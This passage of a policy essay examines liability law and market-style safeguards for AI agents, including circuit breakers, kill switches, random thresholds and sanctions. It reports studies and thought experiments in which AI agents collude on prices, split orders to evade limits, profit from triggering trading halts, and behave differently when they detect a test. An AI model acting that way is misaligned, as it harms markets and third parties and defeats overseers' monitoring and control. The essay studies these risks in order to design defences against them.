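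Compulsory insurance shifts the forecasting to insurers, who do it well when they have many past claims to work from. If an insurer can see whether the firm runs the check, it can charge a premium of $2 million without the check and $1 million with it, before adding its own costs, and the firm will run the check to save $1 million. If the insurer can't see this, it has to charge the same premium either way, and a fully insured firm has even less reason to be careful than an uninsured one with $10 million to lose.

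Agents that fail together are especially difficult to insure. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 2% chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer will nearly always pay between $16 million and $24 million a year, which premiums can cover. If all the customers use the same model and fail together, it will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once every fifty years.

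A company's liability insurance may not cover harm caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability policies. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, had already drafted a much broader exclusion. Some specialists do insure against AI errors, such as Armilla, which began selling this cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. A company whose policy excludes AI is still liable and has to pay from its own money, so victims may get less if it goes bankrupt.

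Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University in New York, proposed in 2024 letting courts award punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, when a smaller accident was a near miss for a catastrophe too large for anyone to pay for. Suppose a careless way of building agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, an expected harm of $100 million. If the same carelessness would lead to five smaller accidents that reach court, each judgment could include an extra $20 million. The developer would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe could destroy or bankrupt it.

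Weil's proposal would require a court to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened, and the two sides' experts could easily differ by a factor of 1,000. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so an accident with $100,000 in compensation would usually support less than $1 million in punitive damages. A developer that expects to pay $20 million for a near miss also has a strong reason to hide it, although other developers could learn a lot from it. Still, the proposal is one of the few that would make a company pay for a disaster before it happens, and a legislature could avoid the constitutional limit by charging a fee instead.

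### The law at the end of 2026

Courts have mostly dealt with simpler cases. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whose request for a reduced fare failed because the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Attribution was easy because the case involved one company and one customer.

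A case in Singapore involved something closer to interacting agents. In 2017 a fault on Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange, left a trading program almost alone in the market, and the program sold ether to other customers' accounts at about 250 times the normal price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and the program's owner sued. The Court of Appeal ruled against Quoine in 2020. It reasoned that because the program only followed fixed rules, the relevant knowledge was its programmer's, and he hadn't set out to exploit a mistake. This reasoning would be hard to apply to an AI agent that works out its own steps.

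The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies from 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defects even if they were careful. If the technology is so complex that a victim would struggle to prove a defect, a court can presume one. The directive covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial losses, such as those of an investor who sold at the bottom of a market crash. Companies can't claim at all. In most cases a manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time, so liability still depends partly on what was foreseeable.

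A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue for negligence, partly by letting courts presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes renewed calls for such rules after several incidents with AI agents, including some during testing. The Product Liability Directive probably wouldn't cover harm a model does during testing, because the model isn't on the market yet.

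The United States has no federal law on AI liability, so victims mostly depend on state law. Members of Congress have proposed several changes.

- The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let both officials and private parties sue, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee.
- The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft, would require developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).
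- The CLAIM Act, a draft by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported in October.

Even strict liability can depend on whether harm was foreseeable. The Future of Life Institute's model state bill (2026) would make a developer that publishes an AI model's weights strictly liable for five years for catastrophic harm from any version of it, but only if the harm was reasonably foreseeable. The bill would exempt businesses that use the model from strict liability, though they could still be liable for negligence. By contrast, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. That would remove much of their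 incentive to look for dangers that the protocol doesn't mention.

The SAFE AI Act would combine liability with regulation. Its three sponsors, from both parties, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a new regulator would evaluate advanced models and could block dangerous ones, while developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. In Shavell's model, this combination works better than either method alone, as long as developers can pay for a good part of the harm. The largest developers probably could in most cases. A start-up with $10 million that builds its own advanced model would still have little reason to pay for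 the $0.5 million check, so the regulator would have to require it.

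## What happens when agents learn the safeguards?

Lawmakers impose liability to change what companies do. Other safeguards also change behaviour, sometimes in unwanted ways, because people and programs adjust to whatever stops, delays or fines them. A safeguard can therefore become less effective over time, even if nobody breaks a rule.

### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. This is now called Goodhart's law. For example, for much of the period from 1973 to 1980, the Bank tried to restrain lending by penalising banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew faster than a set rate. Some companies then borrowed by selling investors short-term IOUs that a bank had guaranteed. This borrowing didn't show up in the banks' deposits. When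 the Bank dropped the penalties in 1980, much of the lending returned to the banks and the measured money supply jumped.

In 1976, the American economist Robert Lucas criticized economists for forecasting the effects of new policies from data on decisions people had made under old ones. A regulator that chooses a halt threshold by studying years without halts makes the same mistake.

Jonathan Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, applies both ideas to AI. Hall sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the UK financial system. He argues that a trading program pursues whatever measure its designers reward, and that if this measure is only a proxy for what they want, the program may later drift away from what they want.

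Agents can adapt to a safeguard by anticipating it, as traders do in the magnet effect. They can keep the measured quantity low while carrying on as before, as the British banks did. They can also take more risk because the safeguard exists.

Suppose a trader has $100,000 and believes share prices never fall more than 10% in a day. She can borrow enough to hold $1 million of shares and still expect to cover any one-day loss. If she assumes that a trading halt after a 7% fall will always let her sell at that price, she might hold $1.43 million. If trading then reopens 9% down, she loses about $129,000, which is more than she has. With the smaller holding, she would have lost $90,000.

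It's hard to say how often agents become less careful because they know safeguards exist. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the benefits of car safety rules by driving less carefully, but much of the later research on seat belts found little sign of this. Letting agents undo their actions without penalty can also encourage carelessness.

### How agents could learn to split their orders

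Suppose a marketplace finds that most sharp price falls followed sales above $10,000, so it delays every such sale by an hour. An agent has $30,000 of shares to sell. Selling immediately costs 0.1% on average, while waiting costs 0.5% because the price may move. A single order would be delayed and cost $150, while three orders of $10,000 would avoid the delay and cost $30 in total.

An agent that tries various order sizes and keeps the cheapest will settle on three orders. It can do this without any information about the limit, and its owner may never notice the change. If 100 agents do this, they still sell $3 million, but the number of large sales falls from 100 to zero. The rule appears to have worked, but the marketplace has lost its warning sign, because prices can now fall sharply without any large sales beforehand.

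The marketplace could respond by adding up each owner's sales over a day. US banks similarly add up a customer's cash transactions over a day and must report totals above $10,000. Since 1986 it has also been a crime to split deposits to avoid a report. But that crime depends on the person's purpose, and a prosecutor would struggle to show any purpose behind an order size that a program found by trial and error. A rule for agents would have to cover the pattern of orders whatever the reason for it, so it would also catch some owners who made three separate decisions to sell.

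### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Competition law bans rival companies from agreeing on prices, so investigators look for meetings and messages. Pricing programs can reach the same result without either. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three colleagues published an experiment in which two simple learning programs sold similar products. Each round, both programs picked one of 15 prices, using only the previous round's prices and their own profits. They tried different prices at first, then gradually chose the more profitable ones more often.

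The pricing programs typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that full collusion would have brought. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both returned to high prices over the next few rounds, so undercutting was unprofitable.

The programs took about 850,000 rounds on average to reach stable behaviour. At one price change a minute, that would take about 19 months, during which a real market would change. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that the programs sometimes explore too little and may never discover that undercutting is profitable, which could also explain some results of this kind. This explanation fits less well where a program punishes a price cut, as it did in Calvano's experiment.

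Some evidence comes from real markets. A study of German petrol stations found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose only if both adopted pricing software. The researchers had to infer from price patterns which stations had adopted it.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated a financial market in which several trading programs had better information than other traders about an asset's value. An informed trader does best by buying slowly, because large purchases raise the price and reveal what she knows. But when there are several informed traders, each is tempted to buy before the others do. The programs learned to hold back, and according to Hall, in some conditions they earned almost as much as a full cartel would.

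The trading programs colluded in two ways. When there was little random trading, a sudden price move showed that one program had traded too much, and the others responded by trading aggressively. When there was too much random trading to detect this, the programs learned to trade too cautiously. In both cases, prices reflected less information and the market became less liquid. A regulator therefore couldn't count on ending the collusion by making it harder for the programs to observe each other.

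Language models need far less practice. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had copies of GPT-4 compete by setting prices, and within 300 rounds the prices were well above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of the models' instructions changed the prices substantially. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in current models.

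### Instructions compared with sanctions

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether rules could prevent this kind of collusion. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. In earlier research, language models in such a market learned to divide the products between them without communicating.

Firms can earn more by dividing a market than by competing in it. Suppose two firms can both make the same two products. Each unit costs $10 to make, and the price of each product is $130 minus $1 for every unit of it the firms make in total. If the firms compete in both products, each makes 40 units of each, the price is $50 and each firm earns $3,200. If each firm takes one product and leaves the other to its rival, it makes 60 units, charges $70 and earns $3,600.

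The experiment used six pairs of models, three with two copies of the same model and three with different models. It had 90 runs under each of three conditions.

| Condition | Rule against collusion | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ungoverned | None | Severe collusion in 50% of runs |
| Constitutional | A written ban in the models' instructions | No reliable improvement |
| Institutional | Public rules with sanctions | Severe collusion in 5.6% of runs |

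Under the third condition, a public rulebook listed the sanctions and explained how a firm could regain good standing. One program checked the market's public results for evidence of collusion, and another applied the sanctions. Neither program directly altered the firms' decisions. The average collusion severity score fell from 3.1 without rules to 1.8.

This is encouraging, but the researchers were testing their own system, and six pairs of models can't show how other models would behave. The sanctions and the collusion scores both relied on market results. If two firms had found a way to collude that didn't affect those results, they would have escaped the sanctions and made the system look better. Real markets are also harder to judge, since a firm may specialise in one product simply because it makes that product well.

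A sanction deters an agent only if it makes collusion unprofitable. In the example with two products, each firm gains $400 a round by dividing the market. If the authority detects this one time in five, the fine must exceed $2,000 a round. The fine must also count against whatever the agent is trying to maximise. If the owner pays it a year later and doesn't change the agent's instructions or training, the agent has no reason to behave differently.

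### Agents that profit from instability

Hall's 2024 speech describes two imaginary trading programs. "Val" estimates what assets are worth and trades when prices differ from its estimates. If all firms move their money to the most successful programs of this type, the market could become efficient in calm times but fragile when something unexpected happens. "Flo" tries to predict what other traders are about to do. Hall worries that Flo would make its largest profits when markets are unstable, and would therefore learn to amplify shocks. This might go unnoticed on ordinary days.

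A program like Flo could profit from a trading halt. Suppose it has learned that prices often fall further after a halt. It could borrow shares and sell them when the price is just above the threshold, helping to trigger a halt, then buy them back more cheaply when trading resumes. Human traders can have the same incentive, and market abuse rules already cover them, but investigators would find it harder to show why a program sold.

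Hall called his argument a thought experiment about future systems and said he wasn't seeing these risks in markets at the time. In October 2025, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Les Commons) reported that Hall had told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets. He returned to the subject in *Principals and Agents*, a speech the Bank of England lists under 11 November 2026. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported Hall's warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity.

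The experiment by Dou and colleagues supports part of this argument. It shows that trading programs can learn profitable strategies that make a market work less well, but it doesn't show that they learn to cause or worsen a crash. The fast traders of 2010 aren't an example of that either, because they were trading as they did on ordinary days.

The lack of real cases isn't very reassuring, because few agents have had the opportunity. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 46% of firms that fully answered an October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA used agents that could act within defined restrictions, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. Both figures cover all uses, not just trading. In November, the Financial Policy Committee still considered the use of agents limited in the most important financial functions. It also thought agents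 could amplify stress even if each one did what its owner intended.

### Behaviour that changes under test

Some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, so a regulator that tests a program like Flo before it trades may miss the problem. Now Finance's *AI丨英央行官員:智能體興起或引發市場崩盤* (2026) reports that in June Breeden compared AI models to teenagers who lie about what they have done and act differently when someone is watching.

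After 1,000 test runs without a failure, a tester would normally put an agent's failure rate below about 0.3%. But if the agent recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in those, only the other 100 runs show how it normally acts, and the upper bound rises to about 3%. The tester usually won't know which runs the agent recognised.

A test can mislead when the system being tested can recognise it. In 2015 US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had found the difference by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model may come to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

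Overseers could instead monitor agents in normal use, but they are losing visibility there too. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Hall adds that agents trained together may develop ways of communicating that people generally can't interpret.

### Making safeguards harder to game

A regulator can make a threshold random. Suppose an agent earns 1% on whatever it sells and nothing if the marketplace blocks the order. With a known limit of $10,000, it sells exactly $10,000. If the marketplace instead draws a new limit every day, anywhere between $5,000 and $15,000 with equal probability, the agent's expected profit on an order of size s in that range is

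0.01 × s × (15,000 − s) / 10,000

Suppose a marketplace blocks orders above a limit that it picks at random each day, with every amount from $5,000 to $15,000 equally likely. An agent that learns this range can multiply each order size by its chance of approval to find the average amount that would get through. This average is highest for an order of $7,500, so the agent orders less than it would under a fixed limit of $10,000, and the marketplace still blocks the order one day in four. But the agent can also place several orders of $5,000, which the marketplace never blocks. Random limits make it riskier to order just under the usual limit, but they don't prevent an agent from splitting a large order into small ones.

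A random threshold for trading halts might not remove the magnet effect either. If a halt could come anywhere between a 6% and an 8% fall, cautious traders might start selling before the fall reaches 6%. The selling would probably be less concentrated, but it could begin earlier.

Using several measures at once leaves agents fewer ways to evade them. A marketplace could limit the size of each order, each owner's daily total and the share of all trading that comes from one AI model. An agent that split its orders to stay under the first limit could still exceed the second. Adding measures helps only if they have different weaknesses. If five limits all applied per account, an owner who could open more accounts could evade all of them. Extra measures also cause more false alarms. If each of five independent measures wrongly stops an agent on 1% of days, the agent will be wrongly stopped on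 about 5% of days.

The regulator could also leave one measure out of the rules and use it only to check whether the rules work. If order sizes fall but sudden price drops remain just as common, the agents have probably adapted to the size limit without becoming safer. The measure stays useful for this as long as nobody attaches a reward or penalty to it.

Hall recommends that firms keep testing trading programs after release, because a program can forget what it learned or change as it adapts to others. He wants some tests to search for inputs that make a program behave badly, and others to run many programs together. That could mean a lot of testing. If 20 agents trade with one another and each gets a new model every three months, the group changes 80 times a year. A regulator would probably have to test each new model briefly and test the whole group only after larger changes.

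Hall also suggests that firms could train trading programs to follow the regulator's rulebook. The written ban failed in the Cournot experiment, but that doesn't refute his suggestion, because the ban was only in the models' instructions and not part of their training. He says firms would still need to test whether a program has learned to comply or only to avoid getting caught.

### Secret thresholds and public rules

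A regulator could keep a threshold secret instead of making it random. This works poorly if agents can test it cheaply. An agent looking for a fixed limit below $1 million can halve the range with every order, so it can locate the limit to within about $1,000 in ten orders. A secret threshold for market-wide halts would stay secret longer, because nobody can cheaply push a whole market down 7% to test it.

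Secrecy also has drawbacks. An unknown halt threshold could scare off buyers, as uncertainty about trade cancellations did in the Flash Crash. People also can't challenge a limit in court or point out that it is outdated if they don't know what it is. And a secret threshold is valuable to traders, so the officials who know it could leak or sell it.

The best compromise is often to publish the rule and keep only the random draw secret. The London Stock Exchange does this with its closing auction, which ends at a random moment within a 30-second window. Traders know about the window but can't plan to cancel an order at the last instant. Tax authorities also publish the tax rules but not the list of people they will audit. A regulator could publish the result after each draw so that outsiders could check that it had followed its own procedure.

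The Cournot experiment also gives a reason to publish sanctions. Agents can take a penalty into account only if they, or the people who train them, know about it. Secrecy is more useful for the timing and location of inspections than for the definition of a violation.

### Safeguards that don't rely on agents behaving well

An agent with $500 in a prepaid account can't spend more than that from it, whatever the agent has learned, and it can't delete a backup it can't reach. These limits work without anyone detecting bad behaviour, as long as the agent can't change or get around them. An agent that can open a second account or borrow money can get past the $500 limit, so the limit has to cover everything the agent can spend.

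Other safeguards remove the reward for the behaviour. Batch auctions, for example, give programs little reason to learn to race. Such designs can still leave other things worth exploiting, including the auction rules.

Halts depend more on how agents behave, because agents can anticipate the trigger or try to set it off. Rules that rely on spotting suspicious patterns are probably the easiest for agents to learn to evade. Hall would keep a kill switch outside the trading program in any case. The switch can stop a program that nobody understands, but if the program behaves normally until a shock hits, its managers will have no reason to use the switch before then.

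## How far do market safeguards carry over to AI agents?

A market safeguard will work on AI agents only if the exchange features it relies on also exist where the agents act. For example, a kill switch outside a program helps only if someone is able to use it. In May 2010 the CME could pause trading in the E-mini because every E-mini order in the world went through its computers. AI agents act in many places at once, and often nobody has a switch that covers them all.

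### What an exchange provides

An exchange can halt trading because orders have to pass through it. For AI agents, the closest equivalent is a company that runs a model on its servers, because the agent has to send it a request for each step and the company can stop answering. But anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run agents on their own machines without sending requests to a company. Payment networks handle most card purchases, whichever model the agent uses, but an agent can delete a file or send an email without going through them.

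An exchange also knows its members, and the members know their clients. Some payment companies are building something similar for agents. According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks see that an agent, not the cardholder, made a purchase. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers linked more than 1.5 million agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 90 each.

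A market-wide halt also needs a number that everyone accepts as a sign of trouble, such as a 7% fall in the S&P 500. There is no such measure for agents' activity. Transactions per minute jump when something goes wrong, but also on the first morning of a sale.

Computer clocks are already closely synchronized, but agents have no trading day. US exchanges measure a fall from the previous day's close, and the London Metal Exchange went back to a market close when it cancelled its nickel trades. Agents work all night, so a monitor would need some other baseline, such as the same hour a week earlier.

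Members of an exchange agree in advance that it may stop them from trading. A marketplace or a cloud host (a company that rents out computers) can write similar powers into its terms, but those terms bind only its own customers.

Pausing is also fairly harmless on an exchange, since someone who can't sell a share for 15 minutes still owns it. Telstra, an Australian telecoms company, has tested agents that repair network outages by moving critical functions to working hardware. Pausing those agents halfway through a repair could prolong the outage.

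Finally, an exchange can reopen after a halt with an auction that uses all the waiting orders to set one price, but an auction can't sort out an AI agent's backlog of emails, bookings and half-finished repairs. An agent that resumes an old plan might also buy something its owner already bought during the pause.

| Feature of an exchange | Best present substitute | Main gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One place through which actions pass | Model providers, payment networks | Open-weight models, and actions that involve no payment |
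| Identified participants | Agent registries, card networks' labels for agents | Registration is mostly voluntary |
| Agreed trigger variable | Payment volumes, requests per minute | Busy periods look like emergencies |
| Common clock | Synchronised computer clocks | No daily close to measure from |
| Authority able to halt | Terms of service of marketplaces, model providers and cloud hosts | Nobody's terms cover everyone |
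| Harmless paused state | Staff who can take over by hand | Few owners can replace their agents at short notice |
| Way to reopen | Raising request limits gradually | Agents may resume outdated plans |

Payment networks and marketplaces have the most of these features, so market safeguards should carry over best to agents that buy and sell through them. A cloud host has less information to act on and might shut down a server running a hospital's appointment system instead of an agent.

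### Who could apply each safeguard

Reid and colleagues divide multi-agent systems into three tiers, and the tier determines who can apply a safeguard. Under singular governance, one organisation controls all the agents. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, which they may write together or take from a marketplace. In an open environment, there is no central authority.

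| Safeguard | One owner | Shared rules | Open environment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt | The company | The marketplace | Each platform, for its own users only |
| Slow | The company | The marketplace | Each website or payment network |
| Cap | The company | The marketplace, through quotas | Owners, and banks for spending |
| Undo | The company, from backups | The marketplace, under its cancellation rules | Banks and courts, for some actions |
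| Try out | The company | Members, in joint tests | Owners, against simulated strangers |
| Revise rules | Managers | Members or the marketplace | Standards bodies and lawmakers |
| Make someone pay | The company bears its own losses | The marketplace, under its contract | Courts, if the victim can find the owner |

A stock exchange is a federated system, because its members compete but accept the same rules. Most of the evidence on trading halts, speed bumps and cancelled trades therefore comes from such systems, and it applies least well to the open internet.

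A company may also misjudge which column it belongs in. For example, a bank might build a customer service agent and test it with people. Once customers send their own agents to talk to it, the bank no longer controls every agent in the conversation.

### Stopping one company's agents, or everyone's

In November OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI decides which jobs run on its systems and can stop them without asking anyone. A paused training job loses time but can usually continue from a saved copy.

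The 35 seconds start when someone gives the order. A loss that doubles every minute grows by about half in that time, but by far more if staff first spend five minutes deciding. A company can also overlook some of its agents. Reid and colleagues warn that when an owner stops an agent, helpers it has started may keep running. They suggest passing the stop signal down to every helper and giving each one a time limit in case the signal gets lost.

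When agents have many owners, nobody has a list of all the agents or the power to stop them. Reid and colleagues conclude that no single operator could halt a failure that spreads across platforms. They also think it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it tried. A cloud host that cut off 10,000 customers because of a false alarm could face many legal claims.

But a halt doesn't always have to reach every agent. Suppose each error causes 1.2 further errors on average, so errors keep spreading. If operators stop a random quarter of the agents, each error reaches a quarter fewer working agents and causes only 0.9 further errors on average, so the spread dies out. Stopping any share above a sixth would be enough. If each error caused three others, operators would have to stop more than two-thirds of the agents.

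A few large model providers might together be able to stop a sixth of all agents, so an agreement among them could be worth having even if nobody else joined. It would work less well if the agents switched to another model as soon as the first stopped responding, as some products do to avoid interruptions. A partial halt is also less useful when the harm depends on the agents' combined actions. For example, someone would have to stop 800 of the 1,000 agents that together offer five times as much stock as buyers will take.

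### A circuit breaker for agents

In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues proposed a circuit breaker for a sandbox economy, with a graduated response running from higher charges to a full pause. The breaker could react to a surge in transactions, to one group of agents taking an abnormal share of a resource, or to agents creating new tools unusually fast. Even a full pause would stop only non-essential activity.

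After a halt, the anomaly would automatically go for analysis, and full operation could resume only once someone had classified it and, if necessary, contained it. This is much stricter than the US market-wide rule, under which trading normally resumes after 15 minutes whether or not anyone knows why prices fell. Explaining the Flash Crash took nearly five months, and an agent economy couldn't stay closed that long. One compromise would be to reopen after a fixed time with low limits on each agent, then raise the limits as the analysis progresses.

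The proposal gives no thresholds, so it has no false-alarm rate yet. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) measured the false-alarm rate of a much simpler breaker. The study recorded how three current language models trade a single share position, then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same choices. The breaker froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price fell by more than three times its typical one-minute variation within a minute. When 400 agents received a false report that the company was under investigation, the breaker reduced the average fall from about 9.6% to 1.1%.

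In a calm hour, the same breaker halted 400 agents based on DeepSeek's model 0.6 times on average, and 400 based on Gemini 2.4 times. At ten minutes per halt, the Gemini agents would be frozen for up to 24 minutes of an average calm hour. Raising the threshold to five times the typical variation reduced the rates to 0.2 for DeepSeek and 1.5 for Gemini. Because the rate differs between models, a regulator would have to recheck the threshold whenever many owners switched models.

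A circuit breaker that monitors a whole economy could raise many false alarms even if each check is very reliable. Suppose it checks one measure every minute and gives a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. It would then raise about 526 false alarms a year. If it also caught two real cascades that year, only one alarm in 264 would be real.

Such a breaker may still be worth having. Suppose a false halt costs $1 million in lost business and a cascade costs $500 million. The false halts then cost $526 million a year, but the breaker prevents two cascades, which would have cost $1 billion. But a marketplace that bears only a tenth of the harm would save $100 million by preventing both cascades, so it would prefer a much looser threshold. A regulator whom the public blames for crashes but not for lost business might choose one that is too tight.

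Graded responses make this conflict easier to resolve. If the breaker starts with a request limit that costs $50,000 each time, the false alarms cost about $26 million a year. If the limit also stops the cascades, or slows them enough for someone else to stop them, the marketplace has a reason to use it too.

Tomašev and colleagues would give several independent bodies the power to intervene and would hide the exact triggers from the agents. They don't settle who would choose the thresholds, but they warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, could capture the central controls and disable them or use them as a weapon. A company that could set the circuit breaker's threshold might choose one that kept halting its competitors. The body that sets the thresholds should therefore not earn money from the agents' transactions. It should also have to publish how often the breaker halted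 transactions and how many of those halts were false alarms.

### When agents act alike

Whether agents need such a breaker depends partly on how similarly they behave. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve staff paper, uses language models to repeat an experiment in which traders receive private hints about an asset's value and can also see the trading history. The models herded less than people do, meaning they less often ignored their hints to follow other traders.

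The four models relied on their private information in 61% to 97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment. In the original study, 32 financial professionals did so in 46% to 51% of decisions. The models took more account of other traders when the researchers told them how to maximise profit, but still tended not to herd. They were also sensitive to labels, making very few rational decisions when red stood for good news and green for bad.

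*Machine Spirits* (2026) gives a reason for caution about the first result. It reports that frontier models that normally trade on an asset's underlying value start following price trends when they trade with trend-followers.

Agents can also act alike without copying each other. If 1,000 agents read the same wrong news report, they will all sell even if each relies entirely on its own information. Hansen and Lee deliberately left this problem out.

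In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured how strongly each model reacted to the gap between an asset's price and its value. They then compared the parts of the models' trades that this gap didn't explain. If those parts were similar for two models, the models were reacting alike to something else, such as a recent trend or an analyst's opinion.

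The leftovers were more similar in pairs of more capable models. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this holds more widely, using models from several companies isn't enough to protect a market.

Independent errors partly cancel out. If each of N models has errors with variance σ², and the average correlation between any two models is ρ, the variance of their average error is

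(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as more models join, but the second doesn't, so it sets a floor on the variance. In the experiment, one model's variance was 0.021 and the floor was 0.010. Even an unlimited number of such models would therefore reduce the typical error by only about 31%, whereas 100 independent models would reduce it by 90%.

The evidence for a link between capability and correlation is weak. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they aren't 21 independent observations. The strongest model was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind today's best models. Weaker models may also give more random answers, which would lower their correlation with any other model. Ross and colleagues suggest overlapping training data as one possible cause but didn't test it.

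They also ran market simulations, each with many agents based on a single model. When the agents had accurate information about the asset's value, their similar behaviour helped keep the price accurate. The agents bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high, and the more agents there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value.

In another version, every agent read eight comments each round claiming that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on the lower figure. The experiment therefore partly tested whether agents would follow bad advice. Pricing worsened as the number of agents increased. With only agents in the market, the average error was five to seven times what it was with only random traders.

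Wang and Saxena's simulation shows that similar agents also cause trouble when they sell because the price has fallen. The DeepSeek agents tended to do this once they were losing money, and 400 of them deepened a crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. Agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna were just as similar to each other, but they didn't trade on price changes alone and left the crash unchanged.

The other is timing. When 400 DeepSeek agents each made a decision every four minutes, a false report always caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%). When their intervals varied between one and ten minutes, it caused one in 13% of runs. But with 600 agents, varying the intervals didn't protect the market, which still crashed in 97% of runs.

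Agents that act alike tend to steady a market when they share a correct estimate of value and trade towards it. They make instability worse when the estimate is wrong or falling prices make them sell, especially if their orders arrive together and few buyers are waiting. A regulator can't tell in advance whether the next news that all the agents read will be true, but it can measure how often they trade in the same direction at the same time and tighten limits when they do so more often.

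### The Bank of England's question

In her June speech, Breeden raised three questions for the Bank to explore with simulations. She asked whether markets that use AI agents are already resilient enough, whether an agent's goals could include public policy objectives such as keeping markets stable, and whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches. These guardrails could limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She didn't propose a threshold or say who would operate the switch.

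Financial markets are the easiest place to build a circuit breaker for agents, because they already have exchanges, identified members and a regulator. But existing halts might not be enough. Wang and Saxena added the US rule that pauses trading in individual shares to their simulation. Prices fell sharply after the false report, but the rule did not pause trading in any of the 300 runs. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average that sets the price band fell along with the price. A breaker for agents would need to react to a fall spread over several minutes, or to the agents' orders.

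A halt would also have to stop the right activity. Halting only AI agents would remove those that were buying as well as those selling. Shutting down a model would also stop agents that use it for things other than trading. Tomašev and colleagues propose pausing only non-essential activity, but someone would have to decide beforehand what counts as essential, and every owner would have a reason to claim that their agent's work is essential.

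In the same speech, Breeden discussed cyberattacks and asked whether banks need systems that let one institution take over another's basic functions, as in a programme that Ukraine launched in 2022. Similar arrangements for AI agents would make it less harmful to stop one, but they wouldn't help much if the replacement used the same faulty model.

Safeguards that depend on human decisions may also be too slow for AI agents. In one of Wang and Saxena's simulated crashes, the price fell to about $91 roughly four minutes after the false report and recovered within minutes. Staff who needed ten minutes to reach a senior official would have missed most of it. The first response therefore has to be automatic, and people can decide afterwards whether to extend it. Making the agents faster didn't solve the problem, since the crash deepened from 9.2% to 35.9% when the DeepSeek agents made a decision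 every minute instead of every four.

Activity could also move elsewhere. If a UK exchange stopped AI trading, an agent with an account abroad might sell there. Reid and colleagues describe a related risk in which another party persuades an agent to continue a conversation on a channel that the shared rules don't cover. An owner can reduce this risk by letting the agent connect only to approved services. But an owner who wants to sell during a crash has little reason to impose that limit, so a regulator would have to require it.

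### A run on hospital supplies

Wang and Saxena rate trading as the riskiest of seven fields for agents, partly because harm happens quickly and people can't easily reverse trades. Supply chains usually move more slowly, but agents could still cause one to run out of stock.

Suppose 200 hospitals each use 100 bags of saline a day and keep a week's supply. One wholesaler supplies them all and has 200,000 bags in stock. A fire at the factory then halves deliveries to 10,000 bags a day for 30 days. The hospitals' AI purchasing agents all read the news within minutes and raise their stock targets to three weeks' supply.

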